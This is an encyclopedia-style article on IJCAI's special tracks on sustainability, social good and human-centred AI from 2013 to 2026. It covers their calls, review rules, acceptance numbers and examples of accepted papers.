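# IJCAI's special tracks on AI for social good and human-centred AI

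## From sustainability to human wellbeing: the first tracks, 2013 to 2021

The International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence (IJCAI) covers all areas of AI research. It began in Washington, D.C., in 1969, and IJCAI (2021) describes it as the longest-running major conference series with such a wide scope. A non-profit organisation of the same name runs it. The conference took place every two years until 2015 and has been annual since 2016, according to CPS-VO's *IJCAI 2021*, an online notice containing the organisation's description of itself.

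Most papers at IJCAI compete in one general pool, the main track. The organisers also run special tracks on themes they choose for the year. Two recent ones concern AI and society: the Social Good track, which began in 2022, and the Human-Centred AI track, which began in 2024. Their predecessors were tracks on sustainability or human wellbeing, which IJCAI ran in 2013, 2015, 2019 and 2020.

### Tracks, workshops and review

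A special track has its own call for papers and its own chairs, and its accepted papers appear in the main proceedings as full publications. Workshops are less formal. They meet just before the main conference, and IJCAI's 2021 call for workshop proposals described their purpose as discussing specialised technical topics. The rules on double submission reflect this difference in standing. For its 2017 conference, IJCAI refused papers already in print or under review elsewhere, but it exempted workshops with a limited audience and no published proceedings, so a researcher could try out an idea at such a workshop and still publish it later.

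Three review terms recur in the calls. In double-blind review, authors and reviewers do not know each other's names. A summary reject is an early rejection without full review. An author response, or rebuttal, is a short period in which authors may answer their reviews before the decision.

### Three aims that the calls mix

Research on AI and society can mean at least three things. Many researchers apply AI to a social problem, such as predicting where a disease will spread. *Artificial Intelligence for Social Good* (Shi, Wang and Fang, 2020) surveys more than 1,000 such papers and defines the theme as using and advancing AI to address societal issues and improve wellbeing. Other researchers study the harm that AI causes, for example when a credit-scoring model rejects one group of applicants more often than another. Still others design AI around how people think, behave and work together.

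One paper can serve all of these aims, but many serve only one. For example, a model of bird migration helps conservationists but may raise no question of fairness, while a test for bias in a language model addresses a harm of AI but does nothing for the climate. The wording of a call therefore matters a good deal, because reviewers who must weigh a paper's impact on poverty or energy use will find little to credit in the bias test, however good it is.

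### Computational sustainability, 2013 and 2015

IJCAI made "AI and computational sustainability" the theme of its 2013 conference in Beijing and opened a special track for it. Carla Gomes of Cornell University, who had helped found the field, chaired the track. Computational sustainability uses methods from computer science, statistics and related disciplines to balance environmental, social and economic needs. Eaton, Gomes and Williams (2014) explain in *Computational Sustainability* that these needs might also interest AI researchers as research problems, because they involve decisions under great uncertainty and at many scales at once, which strain existing methods.

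IJCAI's *Call for Papers* for 2013 listed five domains:

- natural resources and the environment
- economics and human behaviour, including poverty and disease
- energy
- human-built systems and land use, such as transport and agriculture
- climate

Authors could submit two types of paper. A technical paper had up to six pages plus one for references, as in the main track, and had to show how AI could help with a sustainability question. A data challenge paper had three pages in total and described a new sustainability problem, with a dataset that other AI researchers could use. The main track did not accept data challenge papers. At least in principle, the short format let an ecologist with a good dataset but no new algorithm get into the conference.

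Besides the usual measures of quality, reviewers considered a paper's relevance to the theme and its potential impact on sustainability problems. IJCAI did not explain how reviewers should estimate that impact or weigh it against technical originality. Some reviewers came from a special committee and others from the general one. If the chairs found a paper off-topic, they could pass it to the main track for review instead of rejecting it.

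The track accepted 26 papers. Eaton and colleagues compare this with the equivalent track at the conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), which accepted 18 papers in 2011, 21 in 2012 and 16 in 2013. The comparison covers only accepted papers, so it doesn't show how selective either track was.

All of this concerned applying AI to the world's problems. The 2013 call included no questions about harm AI might cause and no topics on fairness or privacy.

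IJCAI held no conference in 2014. The sustainability track returned in 2015, again under Gomes, and the text of its call, *Computational Sustainability (CompSust) Track*, was almost the same as before. The call added a category for emerging applications, allowed dataset papers a fourth page and dropped the criterion of potential impact. More than 60 researchers served on the programme committee, including Michela Milano, who would co-chair the 2020 track.

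IJCAI's *Call for Papers* for 2015, however, replaced sustainability with AI and the arts as the conference theme, and listed further special tracks on machine learning and knowledge representation. Authors in any area could label a paper with the keyword "Philosophical and Ethical Issues", which appeared in a long list of multidisciplinary topics.

### Three years without a sustainability track, 2016 to 2018

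The gap after 2015 began with a decision about special tracks in general. Kambhampati and Brewka (2016), in *Preface*, argue that a flagship conference should bring the subfields of AI back together, so they ran no tracks on single subfields. They kept one special track, on AI and the Web, because it drew on many techniques. Computational sustainability seems to meet the same criterion, but it did not get a track. Instead, IJCAI invited papers on sustainability, health care and transport to the main track. It also chose "Human-Aware AI", meaning AI that works alongside people, as the year's theme. The human-centred aim thus appeared early, but only as a theme within the main track.

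The only themed special track in 2017 was on AI and autonomy, according to the contents list in Sierra (2017), *Proceedings of the Twenty-Sixth International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence*. Michael Luck chaired it. The track covered machines that act on their own, such as driverless cars, drones and personal assistants, and IJCAI asked for work on both the benefits and the risks. Many of its questions were not technical, including what regulation autonomous machines need, whether norms can help to manage them, and what happens to privacy when they hold personal data. Questions about the harms of AI were therefore part of an IJCAI special track two years before the wellbeing track, in a call unrelated to sustainability.

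The 2018 track, "the Evolution of the Contours of AI", was about how the boundaries of AI research had moved and whether the shifts had done any good. One topic was bias by gender, age and geography across the subfields of AI, which concerns researchers more than the people whom AI systems affect. IJCAI's main call again listed sustainability and health care as welcome application areas. Papers on these subjects could therefore still get into the conference in all three years, but they had no chairs of their own and no criterion of social impact.

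### AI for Improving Human Wellbeing, 2019

Gomes returned in 2019 to chair a special track with Jonathan Schaeffer of the University of Alberta. The track, "AI for Improving Human Wellbeing", was much broader than the earlier ones. It covered personal, social, economic and environmental matters, as well as games, entertainment and the arts.

The United Nations' Sustainable Development Goals (SDGs) are 17 goals for 2030, such as ending poverty and hunger. IJCAI said that the agenda behind the goals had inspired the track, and it explicitly welcomed computational sustainability work on one or more of them. Its examples included gender equality, decent work, and peace and justice, none of which had been among the 2013 domains. The SDGs were a guide to topics in 2019 and became review criteria only later, in the Social Good track.

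The more striking change was a set of questions near the top of the call, unlike anything in the sustainability calls of 2013 and 2015. IJCAI noted that some applications would touch on sensitive matters such as physical or mental health, and asked how anyone could ensure that they did what their makers advertised. It also asked whether the field needed standards, safeguards, ethical guidelines or privacy rules, and how researchers would know whether they were making the world a better place.

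Still, the questions were only about whether applications built to help people worked and respected their users. A study of discrimination by an ordinary commercial system would have fitted less easily. The organisers also took it for granted that AI "will make people's lives better" in the long term, and left open only what researchers should and should not do in the meantime.

The call also welcomed "philosophically-oriented" papers alongside technical ones, but this seems to have been standard wording for IJCAI's special tracks in those years, so it is weak evidence of a further opening towards ethics. The same phrase appeared in the 2018 call on the contours of AI and in the 2019 call for the other special track, on human-level AI. The call's particular emphasis on reports from deployed applications is better evidence of what Gomes and Schaeffer wanted, since such reports could show whether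 a system had helped anybody.

Submissions were anonymous, as in the main track. Authors had a practical reason to choose the wellbeing track, since its papers did not count towards the main track's limit of ten submissions per person. The accepted papers have their own part in the contents list of the main proceedings, *Proceedings of the Twenty-Eighth International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence* (Kraus, 2019). In IJCAI's *Press release* (2019), Sarit Kraus, the programme chair, named improving human wellbeing as one of the questions to which the conference was giving special attention.

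### Back to applications, 2020

The 2020 track, chaired by Michela Milano and Sabine Storandt, combined the old theme and the new one in its title, *Special Track on Computational Sustainability and Human Well-being*. The 2019 call had opened with the claim that AI would transform society in ways "not fully understood", while the 2020 call referred more mildly to many transformations in everyday life. Both continued with nearly the same sentence about applications that improve the quality of life of the world's population. The 2020 call then left out the 2019 questions about standards, safeguards and privacy, as well as the explicit mention of the SDGs and the invitation to philosophical papers.

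The rest of the call was close to the 2013 one. IJCAI asked for concepts, models, algorithms and systems that address problems in sustainability and wellbeing, and again welcomed datasets and general challenges. It grouped the domains under natural resources and climate, human wellbeing, and socio-technical systems such as cities, food systems and smart grids. Ageing and biodiversity were new to the list.

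Reviewing was the same as in the main track. Senior programme committee members looked at each paper first. If they saw no chance of acceptance and the area chair, who supervises a group of submissions, agreed, the authors received a summary reject, possibly without a written review. The remaining papers went to several reviewers. Authors then had five days to respond, but only to point out clear factual errors, whereas in 2013 they had been free to answer reviewers' technical questions. The selection criteria were originality, correctness, clarity, significance and presentation. They did not include impact on a sustainability problem, although a reviewer could perhaps have counted it as significance.

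IJCAI 2020 took place online in January 2021 because of the pandemic. The proceedings (Bessiere, 2020) and the conference programme together give the numbers for each track.

| Track, IJCAI 2020 | Submitted | Accepted | Share accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main track | 5,147 | 591 | 11.5% |
| Computational Sustainability and Human Well-being | 96 | 19 | 19.8% |
| AI in FinTech (financial technology) | 188 | 35 | 18.6% |
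| Survey track | 111 | 28 | 25.2% |
| Demo track | 138 | 31 | 22.5% |
| All | 5,680 | 704 | 12.4% |

The wellbeing track accepted about one in five papers, compared with roughly one in nine in the main track. The financial technology track had nearly the same rate as the wellbeing track, so the higher rate had little to do with social aims. Perhaps authors chose the special tracks with more care, or perhaps the chairs were more generous; it is impossible to tell which from acceptance figures alone. In the main track, summary rejects removed 2,191 papers, or 46% of those that met the formal requirements, but Bessiere gives no such count for the special tracks. Nineteen papers is still a small number, seven fewer than in 2013.

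The organisers were still interested in ethics. In the preface to the same proceedings, Bessiere and the conference chair Marie desJardins wrote of a growing concern with the social impact of AI, including its capacity to "reinforce and increase existing inequities". They presented the wellbeing track as part of a long tradition of attention to ethical issues, which seems inconsistent with the track's call, since it included no such issues.

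The main track offers better evidence of that attention. dblp's *29th IJCAI 2020*, a bibliographic record of the proceedings, lists five papers under the main-track heading "AI Ethics". Four are about fairness, for instance in word embeddings (the numerical representations of words that language software uses), and the fifth is about explaining a classifier's output. The 2019 proceedings had no such heading. The special tracks therefore did not widen steadily from the environment to ethics between 2013 and 2020. Attention to ethics in the sustainability and wellbeing tracks rose in 2019 and fell in 2020, while work on fairness became more visible in the main track. The organisers may have intended this division, but the 2020 call contains no explanation of the change.

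### No special track in 2021

The separate track disappeared in 2021. The contents list in Zhou (2021), in *Proceedings of the Thirtieth International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence*, has no section for sustainability, wellbeing or social good. The main track kept its ethics heading, lengthened to "AI Ethics, Trust, Fairness". Sustainability and wellbeing still had a panel discussion, and ethics and governance had another, according to AIhub's *What's coming up at IJCAI2021* (2021).

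That year IJCAI also invited main-track authors to add a statement on the ethical aspects and future social consequences of their work. The invitation reached far more researchers than any special track had. But the statement was optional, and the selection criteria did not include it.

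## The Social Good track, 2022 to 2026

After a year without a special track on social themes, IJCAI opened a new one in 2022 and has run it every year since. The track was called "AI for Good" at first and "AI and Social Good" from 2023. The SDGs became a criterion for acceptance. From 2023 IJCAI also expected authors to work with partners outside AI research, such as charities, public agencies and community groups.

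| Year | Main criteria | Submission types | Author response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Scientific quality; relevance to the SDGs and AI | Research papers, demos, project ideas | No |
| 2023 | Scientific quality; relevance to the SDGs and LNOB; collaboration with civil society | Research papers, project proposals | No |
| 2024 | Scientific quality; real impact on the SDGs; collaboration with civil society | Research papers, project proposals | No |
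| 2025 | Scientific quality; real impact on pressing societal challenges; collaboration with partners and domain experts | Research papers, project proposals | No |
| 2026 | Same as 2025 | Research papers, project proposals | Yes |

### From the SDGs to partners, 2022 to 2024

The 2022 call began with the need to build and use AI responsibly, but the rest was about using AI to make progress on the SDGs. IJCAI judged submissions on their scientific quality and on their relevance and impact "to both the SDGs and AI". Authors also had to state which SDG target indicators their work addressed. The UN uses these indicators to track progress, for example by measuring the share of people with safe drinking water. Few tests for bias could show an effect on such an indicator.

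Unlike the main track, the new track had no summary rejects and no author response.

In 2023, IJCAI added a third criterion, collaboration with "civil society stakeholders" with first-hand knowledge of the problem. It also added the UN's Leave No One Behind principle (LNOB) to the criterion on the SDGs. Under this principle, the worst-off must share in progress on the goals, so a project that raises average incomes but does nothing for the poorest would fall short. The track's deadline was later than the main track's to give several organisations time to work together. Demos moved to the general Demo track.

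The call also favoured teams that included African charities, giving the conference's location in Macao as the reason. This preference was presumably left over from an earlier plan for the venue.

The partner requirement was still fairly weak. Authors had to "identify or refer to" the experts who supplied practical knowledge, and research papers had to refer to work done by or with charities, community groups or public agencies. A team could perhaps have met this requirement by citing a charity's report. In 2024 IJCAI tightened the wording to require that civil society organisations be "active shapers" of the work and that research papers document their involvement. Authors had to state the problem they were tackling, who was taking part, and how they would measure results. LNOB remained in the introduction to the call but was no longer part of the criteria.

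### Societal challenges replace the SDGs, 2025

IJCAI's *Call For Papers And Projects* for 2025 replaced the SDGs in the criteria with "pressing societal challenges", so authors no longer had to tie their problem to one of the UN's goals. The introduction still gave the SDGs and LNOB as examples of global initiatives, and the conference programme, in IJCAI's *AI and Social Good*, still described the track as a way to advance them.

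The definition of a partner also broadened to include "multi-disciplinary domain experts" from the social and natural sciences, as well as government agencies and research institutions. A hydrologist at another university could therefore help a team meet a criterion that had previously been about civil society. This made the track more accessible to scientific collaborations but weakened the guarantee that people affected by a problem had a say in the research.

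IJCAI did not explain these changes, which coincided with a complete change of chairs. Georgina Curto, who had co-chaired the track in 2023 and 2024, left, and four new chairs took over. Two of them had published in the track the year before, according to IJCAI's *AI for Social Good Special Track Accepted Papers*. Hau Chan had a paper on predicting drug use, and Yun Sing Koh had papers on environmental data.

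The 2025 call also listed eleven themes for the first time. Most were areas of application, such as public health, education and smart cities, but one, "AI Ethics, Fairness, and Bias Mitigation", was the track's first explicit invitation to study the harms of AI. The three criteria applied to this work too, so a paper on bias still needed a partner and a real impact.

### Stricter rules on partners, 2026

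IJCAI's *Call For Papers And Projects (AI And Social Good)* for 2026 kept the criteria and themes but required more evidence of collaboration. Authors had to name the participants in the main text and explain their roles, for instance in a paragraph near the list of contributions. IJCAI could reject a submission without review, at any time, if this information was missing. In the 2025 call, IJCAI had already threatened to reject without review any paper that did not meet the criteria. The requirements to describe roles and to do so in the main text were new.

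This rule fits awkwardly with double-blind review, because a partner's name can easily reveal the team. Research papers had to leave out acknowledgements of assistance but still state who the partners were. IJCAI did not explain how to resolve this, but a 2024 paper on transport for disabled passengers offers one solution by mentioning only "a public transit agency from the southern USA" in its abstract.

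For the first time, authors could respond to their reviews, from 7 to 10 April. In rare cases, the chairs could also accept a paper conditionally and reject it later if the final version did not address their concerns.

In 2026, two conference-wide rules made the track less of a separate route into IJCAI. Each person could make no more than eight submissions across the main track, the survey track and the special tracks, whereas in 2025 submissions to the track had not counted towards the main track's limit per author. IJCAI also charged 100 US dollars for a submission if any of its authors had another paper under consideration, so a charity working with a prolific professor would probably have to pay.

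IJCAI also advised authors to consider other tracks, including AI and Health. Roughly a fifth of the papers accepted to the Social Good track in 2025 were about medicine or health, so the track may lose a substantial share of its usual papers.

### Research project proposals

The track's most unusual feature is that it publishes research plans. In 2022 IJCAI introduced "project collaboration ideas", which it renamed "research project proposals" in 2023. The aim was to bring AI researchers together with people working on a social problem before the research was finished.

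A team first writes a paper as long as a normal research paper, which since 2023 has meant seven pages plus two for references. The authors put their names on it and add a page of short CVs. Anonymity would make little sense, because since 2023 reviewers have had to judge whether the team has the right expertise.

IJCAI suggests that the paper start with the problem, then cover the methods, planned case studies, expected results and ways to evaluate them, followed by limitations, ethical considerations and what the authors need to carry out the plan. Since 2024, IJCAI has also asked authors to describe how they set the project's goals with their partners, and whether the solution could grow and pay for itself.

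The review criteria have changed more than the suggested structure. In 2022 reviewers considered feasibility, originality, benefit to the SDGs and an assessment of ethical, legal, social and economic risks. The criteria have omitted the risk assessment since 2023, although the suggested structure still includes ethical considerations. Reviewers may still consider whether a project could do harm, but the criteria do not explicitly give this any weight. They now cover the team, the plan, its likely local impact, whether it can expand and support itself, and its contribution to research.

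Accepted proposals appear in the proceedings like other papers. In 2022 their authors also presented them at the Project Forum, an event for finding collaborators. IJCAI scheduled five presentations for the morning of 25 July. For 2023 it planned a panel of government officials, charities and private companies to comment on each proposal and suggest next steps. The calls from 2024 on include neither event.

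In the last step, teams report back to IJCAI. IJCAI expected the 2022 projects to lead to papers at its 2023 or 2024 conferences. Teams selected in 2023 were to report on their progress at the next three conferences and submit a research paper to one of them. The 2024 call again specified three conferences but gave the years as 2025 to 2026, which covers only two. Since 2025, the calls have mentioned reports from "some selected proposals" at later conferences, without giving dates.

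It is hard to tell whether this has worked, partly because IJCAI's lists for 2024 and 2025 do not mark which papers are proposals. Two papers from 2024 are clearly proposals and can be followed for a year. One was a plan for on-demand public transport in poorly served communities. The team had developed it with riders, city government and other agencies, and intended to test it in a pilot. The other was SUKHSANDESH, a question-answering service on sexual health for rural India, in which an animated figure would speak regional languages to help people with limited literacy.

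Neither project led to a paper in the 2025 Social Good track. Two members of the SUKHSANDESH team returned that year with a new proposal, SAHAY, for detecting suicide risk and connecting people to care. This is only weak evidence that the promise failed, because a year is short for a pilot study and the teams may have published elsewhere. But it suggests that writing a new proposal can be easier than finishing an old project. Teams selected in 2025 or 2026 can still report at later conferences. The next is in Kyoto in 2027, according to Lucy Smith on AIhub.

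### How the partner rule worked in practice

The track accepted 49 papers in 2024 and 58 in 2025, about three times as many as the 19 in the wellbeing track of 2020. Of the 2025 papers, 36 were for the main conference in Montreal and 22 for a second venue in Guangzhou, which AIhub's *What’s coming up at #IJCAI2025?* (2025) describes as a satellite event. The lists do not show how selective the track was because they omit submission numbers. They also do not mark winners of the awards that IJCAI promised in every call.

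The abstracts in IJCAI's 2025 list give a rough idea of how authors met the partner criterion. Seven of the 58 clearly describe work with or for an outside body or professional group, such as a city council, nurses or fisheries managers. About five more mention expert advice, community feedback or links to a public service. The rest, almost four in five, mention no partner. These papers may still have had partners, since IJCAI asked for this information in the paper, not the abstract, and a domain expert may be one of the authors. But many teams evidently did not see collaboration as a main selling point.

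LogiDebrief fits the criteria well. Zirong Chen and colleagues built it to review how emergency call-takers in Nashville handle 9-1-1 calls, because human supervisors can check only a small share of them. The system identifies the type of incident, then checks the conversation against the relevant rules, which the researchers wrote in a formal logic that can express order and timing. A large language model, the type of AI behind ChatGPT, helps interpret what people said. The system then combines the results into a report on the call-taker's performance.

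Nashville's emergency communications department used LogiDebrief on 1,701 real calls and, according to the abstract, saved 311.85 hours. That is exactly 11 minutes per call, so the team probably multiplied the number of calls by a fixed estimate instead of timing each review. The paper still provides evidence that a named public agency used the system on a practical problem.

Lin Jiang and colleagues' paper on restoring electricity after disasters has a strong social aim but mentions no partner in its abstract. Many power companies give priority to areas that send the most repair requests. The researchers found that disadvantaged communities send fewer requests, which can leave them without power for longer. Their method first predicts a range for how long each repair will take. A second program then learns where to send help, balancing speed against equity. That balance is difficult because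 such programs tend to choose repairs with predictable durations, which can put some communities at a disadvantage.

In experiments, the method reduced the average outage by 3.60% and inequity between communities by 14.19% compared with the best existing methods, not with what power companies do now. The abstract reports no use by a power company, so the "real impact" is still a forecast.

A paper on self-driving cars fits the call less well. Bonan Wang and colleagues built a model that predicts where road users will move next, using cause-and-effect relationships in traffic as well as statistical patterns, and tested it on five existing datasets. The abstract mentions no partner, affected community or planned use, though safer driving is a social good. An overlapping team published a similar paper, CDSTraj, in the 2024 track.

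One possible explanation is that the 2025 driving paper started in the main track and moved later. Its submission number is 1005, while 47 of the track's 58 papers have numbers of 8400 or above, and most of the conference's tracks shared one submission system. However, the call does not mention transfers, and the low number could have other causes.

These papers suggest that reviewers treated collaboration as one strength among several, even though IJCAI called all three criteria "mandated". The 2026 rule may be a response, since it requires authors to put the evidence where reviewers will see it.

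### Fairness and ethics in the track

The track accepted research on fairness before IJCAI listed it as a theme. IJCAI's *Accepted Papers List* for 2023 includes a study of gender bias in mental health prediction and a method for grouping data fairly while protecting privacy. A 2024 paper on fairness in detecting depression shares three authors with the mental health study. Health is one of the SDGs, so the two mental health papers probably fit the early calls more easily than a general study of bias would have.

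In 2025, 10 of the 58 papers (17%) had abstracts that describe measuring or reducing unfairness between groups of people, or testing the ethics of an AI system's output. Detecting hateful posts by human users does not count, nor does a passing reference to equity. Including four borderline cases, one of them on how someone could manipulate apps that advise voters, would raise the share to 24%. By the same criteria, about seven of the 49 papers in 2024 (14%) qualify. The difference is too small to show that the new theme had an effect.

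Three of the ten papers from 2025 are about sharing something fairly: hospital resources, the costs and benefits of climate policy, and repairs to the power supply. The others are mainly about bias or ethics in AI systems themselves. Most of the track still consists of applications such as mapping floods, forecasting solar power and diagnosing disease.

Some of these applications raise ethical questions. One 2024 paper presents a system that scores how teachers dress, trained on 11,879 samples from classrooms. The paper argues that the system could help regulate and improve teachers' clothing, but the abstract does not discuss whether teachers would want such monitoring. A partner from a teachers' union might well have raised that question, which is a good reason to involve the people a system affects as well as its users.

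The partner rule is harder to apply to an audit, meaning a systematic test of an existing AI system for bias. The abstract of DECASTE, an audit by Prashanth Vijayaraghavan and colleagues, names no partner. The team tested several large language models for prejudice against Indian castes, using prompts designed to find open and hidden bias in social and cultural life, the economy, education and politics. The models consistently reproduced caste stereotypes, and bias scores were particularly high when Dalits and Shudras, two marginalised groups, were compared with dominant castes.

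A partner could have improved this kind of study. People who have experienced caste discrimination may recognise an insult or assumption that a researcher would miss, and could help decide which stereotypes to test. A 2024 paper on violence against women in Iran did involve a partner, a woman who had campaigned for social rights there. She helped the researchers develop categories for online comments, based on whether a comment expressed empathy, confronted the violence or urged conformity.

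But some audits have no obvious partner. Another 2024 paper tested Google's PaLM 2 and other language models for toxic output about 1,266 identity groups, and no team could work closely with organisations for all of them. The company that makes a model is the partner best placed to fix it, but working with that company could compromise the auditors' independence. Impact is a problem too, because an audit may matter a great deal if the developer acts on it, but that usually happens only after publication.

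The 2025 change helps here, since a scholar of caste now counts as a domain expert. For audits, it would make sense for reviewers to ask who helped choose and interpret the tests, and to accept a well-documented harm as a form of impact. The 2026 call allows this reading but does not state it, and its examples of partners are still mostly organisations that might one day use a system. An author with a strong audit but no such organisation as a partner therefore takes a risk in choosing the Social Good track over the main track, which does not require one.

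## The Human-Centred AI track, 2024 to 2026

IJCAI added a second track on AI and society in 2024. Authors must show that knowledge about people shaped their AI method. Unlike the Social Good track, this track has never required them to work with a partner. Mehul Bhatt, a professor at Örebro University in Sweden, has chaired it alone in all three years.

### What "human-centred" means

The track's 2024 call, IJCAI's *Multidisciplinary Contours and Challenges of Next-Generation AI Research and Applications*, focuses on human cognition and "embodied interaction" as sources of new AI methods. Cognition here includes how people perceive, decide and solve problems, and embodied interaction involves the body as well as words. This meaning of "human-centred AI" is narrower than the general one, since researchers use the phrase for many things, from software that is easy to use to respect for human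 rights.

In a paper in IJCAI's 2025 list, Wei Xiang and colleagues present FlightAxis, a system that stimulates trainee pilots' forearm muscles with electricity to guide their movements in a flight simulator. A large language model generates the guidance from flight manuals. Most trainees accepted this control of their bodies, and they finished tasks faster. They also felt more aware of their mistakes, but the training felt no less demanding.

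The other half of the definition concerns social, ethical and legal demands, which the track treats as design requirements. IJCAI asked for papers on how these demands affect, in practice, the way people build, use, evaluate and standardise AI. A paper on how a privacy law changes the design or testing of a system therefore fits the track better than one arguing that the law is too weak.

The application does not have to help disadvantaged people or address a major social problem. In 2024 the track accepted a paper on a system that helps pilots of ultralight aircraft make emergency landings, and another on a system that writes song lyrics and explains how to sing them.

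### A plan for three years

IJCAI planned the track from the start for 2024 to 2026, whereas the set of special tracks had previously changed from year to year. The first two editions were planned for IJCAI in Jeju and Montreal, and the third for "a premier AI forum" that IJCAI had not yet named. The third edition also took place at IJCAI, in Bremen. The track's cumulative results were to be documented "in an appropriate format" after the three years.

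### From position statements to technical work only

In 2024 authors could submit technical papers or technical position statements. A position statement had to build on recent work, a case study or the needs of a particular field, and raise questions about the challenges of human-centred AI. IJCAI promised some space for exceptional position statements but did not want pure opinion pieces that would have no chance of acceptance elsewhere at the conference.

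For 2025, IJCAI dropped position statements from the track and accepted only new technical work. It gave priority to studies of human behaviour in realistic settings if the findings influenced the design of AI methods. It discouraged pure opinion and behavioural science with no bearing on AI. It also discouraged computational work without a clear human motive and suggested submitting it to the main track.

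These preferences are hard to satisfy together. In 2024 IJCAI particularly welcomed research that combined computing with behavioural experiments. From 2025 it welcomed such research only if a new AI method was the key part. A team that follows the call closely must therefore study people, use the findings to develop a new AI method, evaluate it and report all of this in seven pages.

The 2026 call, IJCAI's *Special Track on Human-Centred Artificial Intelligence*, kept nearly all of this and made open science and reproducibility "a major evaluation factor" where applicable. Authors could submit code and data confidentially, and could also give the chair a link to an online copy. This probably changed little in practice, since 10 of the 11 papers listed for 2025 already had a public link to code or other materials. The qualification "where applicable" helps studies of patients or children,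 whose data researchers often cannot share.

### How review works

The procedure in 2025 and 2026 was as follows:

1. Each author may put their name on only one submission to the track. IJCAI disqualifies submissions that break this rule.
2. Authors submit an anonymous paper and a short motivation statement. The statement explains why the work belongs in this track instead of the main one. For interdisciplinary work, it also describes the collaboration and the authors' scientific backgrounds.
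3. The track checks whether the paper is relevant. An irrelevant paper receives the label "out of scope" and no full peer review, and it cannot move to another track.
4. Relevant papers go to double-blind review. Reviewers consider the track's own priorities as well as originality, correctness, clarity, significance, potential impact and presentation.
5. If another conference has rejected the paper, the authors must supply the rejected version and its reviews. Reviewers see this material only after submitting their own reviews, and then check whether the authors have fixed the main problems.
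6. All authors learn the result at the end, with no author response along the way.

The 2024 call already limited each author to one submission and did not allow author responses. Every paper was to receive at least two reviews. The call had no motivation statement or out-of-scope label.

The relevance check saves the time of reviewers who understand both AI and behavioural research, and the track may have been short of them. On 13 January, six days before the paper deadline, Bhatt (2026) asked a mailing list for programme committee volunteers in *IJCAI-ECAI 2026 Special Track on HAI*. The motivation statement probably helps too, because authors who struggle to write it may realise they should submit to the main track. The limit on submissions stops a few large laboratories from filling a small track, although a professor with three suitable papers must choose between them.

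Authors whose papers are rejected as out of scope mainly lose time. In 2026 papers were due on 19 January and reviewing was to start by 1 February, so the track presumably made most of its decisions on relevance around then. But these authors had to wait until 29 April, 100 days after the deadline, for the result, and could not submit their papers elsewhere in the meantime. They also received no full reviews to use in improving their papers or to send to the explainable AI workshop that invited the track's rejected papers in 2025.

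IJCAI did not explain the delay. Telling these authors in February would have let them try another conference much sooner, without adding work for reviewers. Allowing transfers would have been even more generous, and the chairs of the 2013 sustainability track could transfer off-topic papers. Mistakes are also harder to correct without an author response, since authors cannot point out that someone has misunderstood their paper's human motive.

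It is also unclear who reads the motivation statement. If reviewers read it, details about the authors' backgrounds could reveal who they are, as naming partners can in the Social Good track.

### What the track accepted

IJCAI listed 11 papers in the track in both 2024 and 2025, about a fifth as many as in the Social Good track. Judging by the abstracts, seven of the 2024 papers and eight of the 2025 papers included a study or evaluation with human participants. The priority given to behavioural studies in 2025 therefore made little visible difference, perhaps because most authors were already doing them.

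#### Learning one person's values

*Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (Blair, Larson and Law, 2025) closely matches the call. Developers often train AI using a reward model, a program that scores the AI's behaviour based on feedback from many people. A single reward model for everyone can suppress minority views. Psychologists have also found that people often work out their preferences while thinking about a new situation. The team therefore built a system that learns one person's values through conversation.

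The system first shows the person varied examples of an AI agent's behaviour and asks for comments. A large language model then suggests which features the person seems to care about and others worth considering. Next, the system selects the example with the most uncertain answer. It calculates uncertainty as 1 − |p − q|, where p is the probability that the behaviour fits the person's values and q is the probability that it does not. Probabilities of 50% and 50% give the maximum of 1, while 95% and 5% give 0.1. The person comments on this example too, and the language model uses the whole conversation to judge new behaviour.

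In the first study, 21 people judged whether an agent picking apples on a small grid was behaving respectfully. The system predicted their judgments with 68% accuracy (weighting respectful and disrespectful cases equally), compared with 59% for a similar system without the reflective conversation. A simple neural network trained on everyone's answers together reached 48%, about as good as guessing. Participants evidently meant different things by respect, and only one pair used the same set of features to judge it.

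The second study was less favourable. Nine people chose what a self-driving car should do in moral dilemmas, and the system reached 65%, compared with 53% without reflection. The size of this gain is very uncertain because so few people took part, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 4 to 27 percentage points. Simple networks did better, reaching 79% when trained on one person's answers and 77% when trained on everyone's, but they used 30 examples per person, while the conversational system used only six.

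The gains of 9 and 12 points are therefore evidence that reflection helps, but not that the system is always the best choice. Blair and colleagues recommend it mainly where people disagree and data are scarce. All participants came from one university, and neither task was much like the realistic settings IJCAI wanted.

#### Fact-checking with journalists

Filipe Altoe and colleagues built a system that checks a claim, gives a verdict and writes an article explaining it. It was 12% better than the best earlier method at choosing among several verdicts. The team then asked 103 professional journalists, 93% of whom had fact-checking experience, to evaluate the system. The study supported the quality and transparency of the explanations, but also showed that such systems need clear rules for choosing sources and assessing bias. The team concluded that the system should help journalists, not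 replace them. The abstract does not report whether the system made the journalists' own fact-checks faster or more accurate.

#### A ride-hailing system without a new human study

*HCRide* (Jiang, Yang and Wang, 2025) presents a program that assigns ride-hailing passengers to drivers. It is designed to make waiting times shorter and fairer while limiting how often drivers end up in areas they dislike. The researchers tested it on records of 1.07 million orders in Shenzhen and 214,000 in New York. In New York, compared with the strongest existing method, it reduced the average wait by 2.02% and unfairness between passengers in the same area by 5.39%, and it sent drivers to unwanted areas 10.21% less often.

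The paper's design draws on the team's earlier qualitative research, in which passengers wanted waits similar to those of people nearby and drivers wanted to work in particular areas, such as close to home. This background appears only in the full text. The abstract mentions no study of people, so from the abstract alone the paper looks like the computational work that IJCAI wanted to send to the main track.

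The link between those findings and the program is weaker than it seems. The program estimates drivers' preferences from how often each driver visited an area, because the team did not ask the drivers in the data what they preferred. But Jiang and colleagues write that companies often send drivers to places they would not choose, so frequent visits may reflect past company orders as much as a driver's wishes.

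Another problem is that the program's definition of fairness allows longer waits where there are many passengers for each driver who likes to work there. People in a neighbourhood that drivers avoid could therefore wait longer and still count as fairly treated, unless the company adjusts the formula. A study with those passengers could have tested whether they consider this fair.

#### An experiment without a new method

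The track has not applied its technical requirement very strictly. Guangrui Fan and colleagues' 2025 paper is mainly a behavioural experiment in which 247 people proposed solutions to plastic pollution over two rounds. Early suggestions from AI made the solutions more creative overall but kept people closer to the AI's ideas, while later suggestions led to more varied thinking. Labelling the suggestions as AI-generated made people more likely to use them. The abstract includes guidelines for designing creative software but no new AI method.

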